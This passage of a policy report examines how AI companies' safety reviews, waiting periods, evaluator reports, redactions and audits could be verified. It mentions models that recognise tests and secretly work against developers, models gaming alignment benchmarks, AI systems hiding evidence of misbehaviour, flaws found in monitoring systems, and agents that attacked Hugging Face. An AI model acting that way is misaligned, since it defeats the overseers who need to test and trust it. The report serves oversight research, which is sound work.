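The 86% figure counts every finding without a documented response, including any flaw the developer repaired quietly or announced as repaired without crediting the evaluator. Companies may therefore have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings. If they had silently fixed half of the 154 findings without a documented response, they would have addressed 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The study can't determine whether the real share is closer to 14% or 100%, because that would require access to the companies' records.

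A documented response also does not show that the repair worked. The UK institute, for example, could not properly test OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. An exit rule could address both problems by requiring the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before the blocked use begins, and to let the evaluator retest any repair. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up modelled on those industries.

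### Safety conditions or fixed limits

Some researchers doubt that safety findings should govern the pace of AI development, at least for now. Amodei is open to limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but he prefers blocking the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. His main argument is that a company that wants to move faster under such a rule has to make its models safer, an incentive that a compute limit doesn't provide.

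Lifland disagrees and prefers compute caps. He thinks disputed judgement calls about blocking a model are unavoidable, given how immature the science of risk assessment is. Bayes' rule shows the difficulty:

odds of danger after the test = odds before × P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass | safe)

Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a new model would secretly work against its developer, and the exit rule permits at most 0.5%. The tests would need to be about ten times as likely to pass a safe model as a dangerous one. If a dangerous model recognises most tests and passes 90% of the time, while a safe one always passes, a pass lowers the estimated risk only from 5% to about 4.5%. These tests can't satisfy the exit rule, but the company can still satisfy it by arguing that the initial estimate should have been lower, which no measurement will settle.

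A compute cap avoids this argument. An auditor can count how many chips a company uses for capability research without knowing whether the resulting model is deceptive. The auditor must still decide what counts as capability research, and a team training a model to write better code could call that work a customer product. In the example disclosure from Larsen and Dean, independent auditors check how the company divides its compute between serving customers, safeguard classifiers, capability research, other research and idle time. Their reallocation also raises the share for safeguard classifiers from 4% to 11%, and the share for other research by the same amount. Fixed limits can therefore free compute for safety work, although they don't require that work to succeed.

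The serious objection to a fixed limit is the same as the objection to expiry. A company can stay under a 15% cap and still train a dangerous model, only more slowly, and the cap gives nobody a reason to stop when the tests go badly. Larsen and Dean accept that the extra year they expect a cap to provide would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to negotiate something more durable.

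The two sides are closer on who should be able to stop a model. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases as well as internal training or deployment, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports giving it that power. He expects contested judgements and large problems, but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

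## What is published, when, and who controls the text

Most people outside a company learn how a safety review went only from published documents, such as system cards, periodic risk reports, evaluators' own reports and accounts of incidents. These come out on different schedules, and companies control some of them much more tightly than others.

### Four kinds of document

A developer usually publishes a system card on the day it releases the model. If it postpones the release, it can postpone the card too, and it may never publish one for a model that it shelves or keeps for internal use. The company writes the card and decides what it includes and how it describes outsiders' work. In a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI answered that it reports evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".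 In November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that Anthropic had written its own summary of evaluators' findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators could also publish independently, but only after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

Risk reports are published on set dates rather than at model launches. Anthropic, for example, issued them in February and August 2026. A company can't postpone a report by delaying a launch, and the report can cover models that are never released to customers. Anthropic writes the report, gives METR a fuller private version and publishes a redacted one.

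METR's reviews help readers judge how far to trust the public version. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but found its evidence inadequate to establish this. Someone who read only Anthropic's text might have accepted a correct conclusion on insufficient evidence.

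These reviews can take a long time. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. The second covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. By then METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

An evaluator's own report depends on an agreement with the developer and often appears around the time of a release. In a short summary dated 9 June 2026, METR (2026) described running Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. METR disclosed both the tasks' limits and its use of other evidence, so readers could see how much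 of the conclusion came from the tests.

Some evaluations produce no public result. AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The exercise showed that such an audit was technically possible, but the public learned little about Gemini from it.

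The developer usually writes the account of an incident. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outside organizations. The UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose, while the testing company Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated. OpenAI added that the tests used reduced safeguards and "did not reflect ordinary deployment". That may well be right, but readers learned of the incident and OpenAI's interpretation of it together.

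In September 2026, OpenAI set itself targets for reporting incidents. Press reports gave them as six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for minor investigations. But a case is presumably ready to disclose only once the company has worked out what happened, so the six days could begin long after the incident. OpenAI also decides which investigations are minor, and a serious incident that takes months to investigate seems to fall under neither target.

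| Document | Trigger | When it is due | Who writes it | Who may cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Public release | By custom, on release day | The developer | The developer |
| Periodic risk report | The calendar | At intervals the developer sets | The developer | The developer, though a reviewer may see the private version |
| Evaluator's report | An agreement with the developer | As agreed, often near a release | The evaluator | The developer, on the grounds in the agreement |
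| Incident disclosure | An incident | Within the developer's own target, or a deadline in law | Usually the developer | The developer |

### How seven accurate results can mislead

Suppose a company runs ten safety tests on a model, the model fails three, and the company publishes only the seven passes. Every published figure may be accurate, but readers can't tell that the model failed three other tests.

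This misleads them more than the difference between 100% and 70% suggests, because the missing results are the most informative ones. Suppose the model is either sound, in which case it passes each test with a probability of 95%, or flawed, in which case it passes with a probability of 70%. A reader starts out thinking the two are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.70/0.95, and each failure multiplies them by 0.30/0.05, which is 6:

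seven passes: (0.70/0.95)^7 ≈ 0.12

seven passes and three failures: 0.12 × 6^3 ≈ 25

The chance that the model is flawed falls from 50% to about 11% given only the seven published results, but rises to about 96% given all ten.

If a company publishes seven passes, a suspicious reader who knows it ran ten tests could guess that the model failed the other three. But readers rarely know how many tests were run, and without that number the passes are very weak evidence. A model that fails half its tests will, on average, pass seven out of 14.

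Companies sometimes acknowledge that they publish only some of their results. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a web page of safety scores and promised to update it with major model releases (Wiggers, 2025, *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*). OpenAI described the contents as "a subset" of its evaluations. It may have had good reasons for its selection, such as leaving out tests that every model now passes, but readers can't check this from the page.

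### Announcing the tests and the date beforehand

The company in the example could have published a list of its ten tests before running them, with the pass mark for each and the date the results would appear. On that date, readers would see only seven results and ask about the other three. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a broken tool or test details that could help someone build a weapon. The company can account for missing results by giving every test on the list one line in the report, stating whether the model passed, failed or never took it, or why the company is withholding the result.

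If a developer commits to a publication date but doesn't list what it will publish, readers can check whether the report is on time but not whether it is complete. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the programme through which it gave Claude Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners. It promised a public report within 90 days, which made the report due by 6 July. A report on the software flaws that partners had repaired could meet that commitment while leaving out the ones they hadn't.

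Evaluators have started to announce their plans. On 13 November 2026, before a six-week pilot inside OpenAI, the research organisation Transluce set out what it would assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has committed to two reports from a four-month pilot at the same company. It will test four claims about OpenAI's models:

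- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

If Apollo's reports covered only three of these, readers would notice. The approach follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. But a developer can make its claims so modest that they are easy to confirm, so evaluators need some say in the wording.

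A company that registers its tests in advance can still mislead in other ways. For example, it can choose ten easy tests, or it can privately try 20 on an earlier checkpoint and register the ten that went well. The second tactic is hard to prevent unless outsiders help choose the tests.

A company can also get a pass to report by repeating a test. If a model passes only one time in five, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5). The plan therefore has to fix the number of runs and how to combine their results.

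A registered list also doesn't cover unexpected findings. Testers may discover the most worrying behaviour while doing something else, and a company could report all ten planned results faithfully without mentioning it. A separate promise to report any serious finding, planned or not, would formally cover these cases, but outsiders couldn't tell if the company left out a finding they didn't know to expect.

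### Three model reports from spring 2025

A company can publish every test it ran and still leave readers unable to interpret the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports with STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of their time. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

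The researchers found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight were fully met. The totals for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its biology tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic did so for at most 11 of 23 criteria on any test, and Google DeepMind for at most 5 of 19.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example test question or a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities. None specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, a criterion that also covers whether the developer registered this in advance. Without advance registration, readers can't tell whether a company decided what would count as dangerous before or after it saw the scores.

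Google DeepMind's original report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggested no progress. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommended a harder format only after the report came out. In that format, the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The format OpenAI used may therefore have been too easy to separate the two models.

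McCaslin also helped to create STREAM, so the comparison comes from people with a stake in the standard. However, two analysts scored most tests independently, and the companies could object before the researchers settled the results. The figures cover three reports from 2025 and don't show how much the same companies disclose now.

### The fight over evaluators' reports

Developers can edit their own documents with little resistance, but they are not supposed to control what independent evaluators publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to accept this in September 2026. Amodei wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

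Reuters' investigation *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reports that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) recounts that, according to one of them, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

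The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but confirmed that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. By the companies' own accounts, then, not every arrangement was "without editorial control".

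The companies' main argument concerns trade secrets. Embedded evaluators may see how a company trains its models and could take that knowledge to a rival. To prevent this, the companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. These measures address leaks by individuals but don't settle what belongs in a report, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method doubled the speed of a company's research, competitors would want to know how it worked, and so would anyone trying to judge how soon the company might lose control of the process.

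Safety is also a reason for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. A report that taught other developers how to move faster would also work against the slower pace Amodei has called for. But the company decides what is secret, and it also has commercial reasons to keep embarrassing information private.

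On 18 September, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and both findings and evidence to be made public. Companies could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to publish their disagreements with company staff, speak directly to boards and have protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

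The letter accepts intellectual property as a reason for redaction, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much can be redacted on those grounds and who decides. It doesn't name anyone to settle disputed redactions. Its time limit is still an important protection, because a company that can review a draft indefinitely can block publication without redacting anything.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September, include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use the next day. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its supervisors, because there may be no known fix. A maximum delay would let evaluators publish in either case.

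### What companies have cut

Some early redactions were fairly small. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of these cuts affected METR's conclusions. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's case and the redactions for the public version, so readers could learn about the redactions from a reviewer that had seen the full text.

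Comments on a draft can change a report without removing any facts. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand logs. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and that the investigators also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented. The investigators said they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified. Readers see only the final wording, so it is difficult for them to judge changes of emphasis.

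In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Press accounts of the terms seemed to conflict. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

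Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which largely confirmed both accounts. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

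Heavy cuts are not surprising in a report on the speed of a company's research, which is commercially sensitive, but these cuts removed evidence where readers most needed it. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. If the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, readers could more easily have trusted METR's reading without seeing it. Instead, outside researchers who doubt that reading, as Tadepalli does, have to argue about it without the most useful data.

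A company can also mislead by its choice between two accurate phrases. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

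The public learned of this difference because METR had read both versions and could describe it. METR also has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. In its spring report on four companies, METR similarly told readers that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. According to METR (2026), those companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. Such statements reveal almost none of a company's secrets and help readers know when to be careful.

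*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes comparable terms from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Many safety researchers made the same criticism to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

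Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on an employee's mistaken remark. But if an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues reran a test until the model passed, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds the records of the earlier runs.

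## What can be verified, and by whom

Anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale, but few people outside the company can see when training ended, what staff did with the model before launch, or what a report left out. Verifying most parts of a review window depends on records of what happened inside the company. For example, Apollo could confirm an engineer's remark about a rerun test if it found the records of the earlier runs.

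### Who can see the evidence

| Part of the commitment | What would confirm it | Who can see that |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A launch announcement, or the records of the training run | The public for a launch; an auditor or staff for the end of training |
| Length | Evidence for both the start and end dates | The public, if both events are public |
| Blocked use | Logs of every job that ran the model, and a list of who could open it | An auditor with the logs; the staff who did the work |
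| Exit rule | The dated decision, and the results its signatory had seen | An auditor, unless the company publishes them |
| Publication promise | The document and its date; for completeness, the full list of tests and the unredacted text | The public for the date; an auditor or embedded evaluator for completeness |
| Exceptions | A dated record of each exception and the reason for it | An auditor; only staff, if nobody wrote it down |

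Anthropic's 14-day wait runs from the end of training to the first permitted research use. Neither event is public, so outsiders can't check whether 14 days passed. An evaluator's access window is easier to check because the developer and the evaluator both know the dates, and either can dispute the other's account.

Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the 186-page August report moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

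Reviewers with private access can verify more than those without it, though it matters who picks the documents. When METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The company chose which documents to share and how to answer, though an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. A reviewer who can search the company's systems depends less on those choices.

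### How filing a hash works

Under Wang's proposal for a 10-day wait, the developer files a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. The procedure could work like this:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint and runs its files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. A large model fills many files, so the developer hashes each one, lists the results and hashes the list.
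2. The developer sends the final string to the auditor, who never receives the weights and can't reconstruct them from the string.
3. The auditor records when the string arrived and returns a signed receipt. If the auditor also publishes the string, the two of them can't quietly agree on a different one later.
4. When the company starts using a model, the auditor computes the hash of the files that the company's servers are loading.
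5. If the two strings match, the auditor looks up the filing date and checks that the wait is over.

Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one. A match therefore shows that the weights on the servers are the ones the developer filed. It also shows that those weights existed by the filing date, because nobody can compute the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet, so a company that finishes training on 20 March can't later claim that it finished on 1 March.

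The weights may be older than the filing, but this does no harm under Wang's rule because if a company files late, its review window also starts late.

Hashes would also help external evaluators. SecureBio had to rely on OpenAI to identify which checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol represented the launch version. If OpenAI had filed hashes of both the tested version and the version on sale, an auditor with access to the servers could have checked whether they were the same. SecureBio couldn't have done this alone if it had access to the model only through an interface, because it wouldn't have had the files.

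A matching hash is not evidence that the company refrained from using the model. A developer could file a checkpoint at 9:00 and start using it at 9:05, and the hash would be the same as if the model had gone unused for a month.

Near-copies are also a problem. Changing one weight in its last decimal place gives a model a different hash but leaves its behavior identical. Developers also change a model's files for honest reasons, when they convert its weights to less precise numbers to make it cheaper to run. An auditor could check such a conversion by repeating it on the filed checkpoint, hashing the result and comparing that with the files on the servers. Wang's rule would forbid staff to use an unfiled checkpoint, so running an unfiled near-copy would be a breach. But the auditor would still have to find it by inspecting what the servers run, instead of waiting for the company to send hashes.

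Filing a hash also provides no evidence of how good the testing was, because every hash would still match if the company ran no tests during the wait.

### Usage logs and accounts of computing power

An auditor needs usage logs to find out what staff did with a model during the review window. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to log every job that runs on their chips, including details such as the user, the time, the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training. Each company would then use AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and convert the hours on different types of chip into a common unit. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

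The published totals would not be enough to check a waiting period. A company might disclose that 64% of its compute went to capability research, but readers couldn't tell which model the researchers had used. An auditor with the underlying log could find every job that ran the new model.

The auditor would have to sort those jobs differently for Anthropic's promise. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, whereas Anthropic forbids only research "aimed at" better models. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are unclear, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can do much capability research under another label. That is reasonable for a cap on a company's total compute, where a few misclassified jobs hardly change the result, but it is less reassuring for a promise to wait,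 which a single misclassified job could breach.

A developer could also leave some of its chips out of the log. To detect this, an auditor can compare the logged hours with the hours that all the developer's chips could have run. Because the developer doesn't write the invoices from chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers, the auditor can use them to check the number of chips.

If the company sends the auditor a hash of each day's log at midnight, any later edit to that log will produce a mismatch, but the auditor can't use the hash to detect entries that were never made.

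AI systems, as well as people, may hide evidence of misbehaviour. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to do this, and that companies should treat the tools they use to observe them as critical to security. Researchers have found weaknesses in the related systems that monitor AI agents inside companies. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found a number of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring systems, also in three weeks.

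### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's 14-day promise depends on the purpose of the work. A log may show that an engineer ran a job but not why, so somebody has to ask the engineer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to employees. Their work includes verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, which should cover the 14-day promise.

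METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the best documented. Its six-person team has company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR publishes its results, but for its November assessment it agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

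Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. CyberScoop reports that SecureBio has "employee-like access" too, but much less is public about its terms. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership in September, it said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Accenture's and SecureBio's rights to publish could therefore differ considerably from METR's.

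Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from the companies for this work, and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But Anthropic pays Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology.

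Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that even METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. He also considers METR understaffed and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

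Gyges is right about authority. His doubts about independence are reasonable, but METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it disputed the company's description of its own progress. An evaluator checking a 14-day wait also needs access and the right to report a breach more than it needs the power to stop one. An evaluator who reports a breach may not be invited back. A fixed-term contract that the company couldn't end early because of an unwelcome finding would reduce that risk.

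Deep access also creates security risks for the company. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such attacks are a good reason to have evaluators work on the company's own hardware. But the company may then be able to see which files the evaluators open and whom they contact, which could discourage staff from approaching them.

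### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees may know about a use of the model that nobody logged or a test result that nobody wrote up. Evaluators will hear about it only if employees feel safe talking to them. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers argued publicly about the limits of such contact.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October. The alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

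OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

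Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

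Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an invited evaluator about a real safety problem.

Either way, the episode makes it harder to rely on staff for evidence. The three wrote that the company's statements about their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". An OpenAI engineer who learns that a team used a blocked model now has to guess how much they are allowed to tell an evaluator, and may well decide to say nothing.

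A company could remove most of the guesswork with a written rule that allows staff to answer any question from an embedded evaluator and to raise concerns unprompted, while the evaluator's own contract governs what becomes public. An employee who reveals too much would then have told only someone already bound to secrecy. The company could still retaliate under another pretext. In January 2025, METR suggested stronger whistleblower protections as one way to assure the public that companies follow their own policies.

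### Auditing a 14-day wait

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and promises not to use it for capability research until 15 March. Until then, staff may use it for alignment research, security monitoring and customer products, as they may at Anthropic. The company has 100,000 chips and gives an auditor everything the auditor asks for.

The auditor first checks when the review window started. It looks in the training records for the last change to the weights, then checks the final checkpoint against a hash that the company filed on 1 March. If engineers trained the model further on 5 March, the files on the servers won't match the hash, and the auditor will need a rule for whether the review window restarts.

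The auditor then has to find every copy of the model, including compressed versions and versions with extra training. Storage records should show who copied the files and where the copies went. A search of the usage logs for the model's name alone would miss renamed copies.

Next the auditor accounts for the chips. In 14 days, 100,000 chips can run for 33.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the logs and known idle time cover 33 million. The missing 600,000 chip-hours are less than 2% of the total, and faulty logging may explain them. But they equal nearly 1,800 chips running for the full 14 days, which is enough to run more than 110 copies of the model if each copy needs 16 chips.

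The permitted uses take the most work to check. If staff ran two million sessions with the new model, the auditor couldn't read them all, but it might read 3,000 at random and find no capability research. By the same 3/n rule that testers use for rare failures, it could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of sessions broke the promise. That still allows for up to 2,000 forbidden sessions, and the limit holds only if the auditor would recognise one. The auditor would do better to also search specifically among sessions run by capability researchers or involving the code that trains new models.

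The auditor should also test the block by asking a capability researcher to try to open the model. It can interview engineers separately about how they used the model that fortnight, and check that the first research job in the logs is dated 15 March or later.

If all of this goes well, the auditor can report that it found no forbidden use on the computers it examined. Several gaps would remain:

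- **Outside accounts.** If the company sells the model during the wait, a researcher can use it through a personal subscription. The company's records would show an ordinary customer.
- **Later training.** The model may write code or answer customers during the wait, and the company may train its next model on that material after 15 March. The new model would then have helped to build its successor, although nobody used it for research during the 14 days. Larsen and Dean's disclosure separately counts customer traffic that feeds back into training, which would help an auditor trace this.
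- **Purpose.** An engineer asks the model to speed up some data-processing code for a product, and a colleague uses the same code to prepare training data. The auditor can see the request but has to infer the intention.
- **Ideas.** An alignment researcher learns something from the model about a flaw in its training and mentions it to a colleague over lunch, which leaves no record.

A company can close some of these gaps more easily by changing the promise than by auditing harder. It could forbid training on anything the model produced during the wait. It could also adopt Wang's rule and block every internal use except safety testing. This would be much easier to verify than Anthropic's narrower rule, because the auditor would have to guess the purpose of far fewer sessions.

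The result of such an audit should at least be easy to publish. An auditor could report that a company completed a 14-day wait, or broke it on day six, without revealing anything about how it trains its models. By contrast, most of the best evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was redacted because it was commercially valuable.

### Proof that a company followed a procedure

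Even a perfect audit of the 14-day review window would show only that the company waited, not whether the model is safe. The model could still deceive its developers on day 15, and a company could break its promise with a model that turns out to be harmless.

An auditor who also checks the testing can confirm that the company ran its listed tests on the right checkpoint and reported every result. This is worth having, but somebody still has to judge whether passing those tests makes the model safe enough to use.

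In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that most talk of verifying whether a powerful model might try to escape human control is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring this. A model may also do well on alignment benchmarks because its training taught it to game them. Cotra finds companies' claims about these risks too imprecise for anyone to cleanly confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about a company's models, find ways to test those hypotheses, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

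Publishing the evidence would let rival companies copy safety methods that work, which they can't easily learn from one another in private. Scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

Cotra's criticism applies much less to a promise such as "no capability research for 14 days". The promise needs tighter terms, but an auditor can look for evidence that the company broke it before the science of AI risk is settled. It is therefore sensible to start audits with procedural promises. However, this also tempts companies to advertise the audits they can pass, and customers may take "independently audited" to mean that someone found the model safe.

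Evidence about safety will also require more trust. Cotra accepts that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she wants those scientists to be able to form their own view of the difficult scientific judgements. She thinks the Hugging Face investigation she worked on came fairly close to this. The investigators published an appendix on their methods but not their prompts or code, so another team couldn't have repeated the analysis exactly, even with the same logs.

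## When governments set the window or enforce the promise

An evaluator inside a company works there by invitation, and the company can rewrite the promise the evaluator is checking. A government can limit that freedom by reviewing models itself, setting a waiting period or a deadline by law, or holding a company accountable for departing from its own published policy.

### The US government's review

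The review the US government set up in 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed the order establishing it on 2 June, days after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

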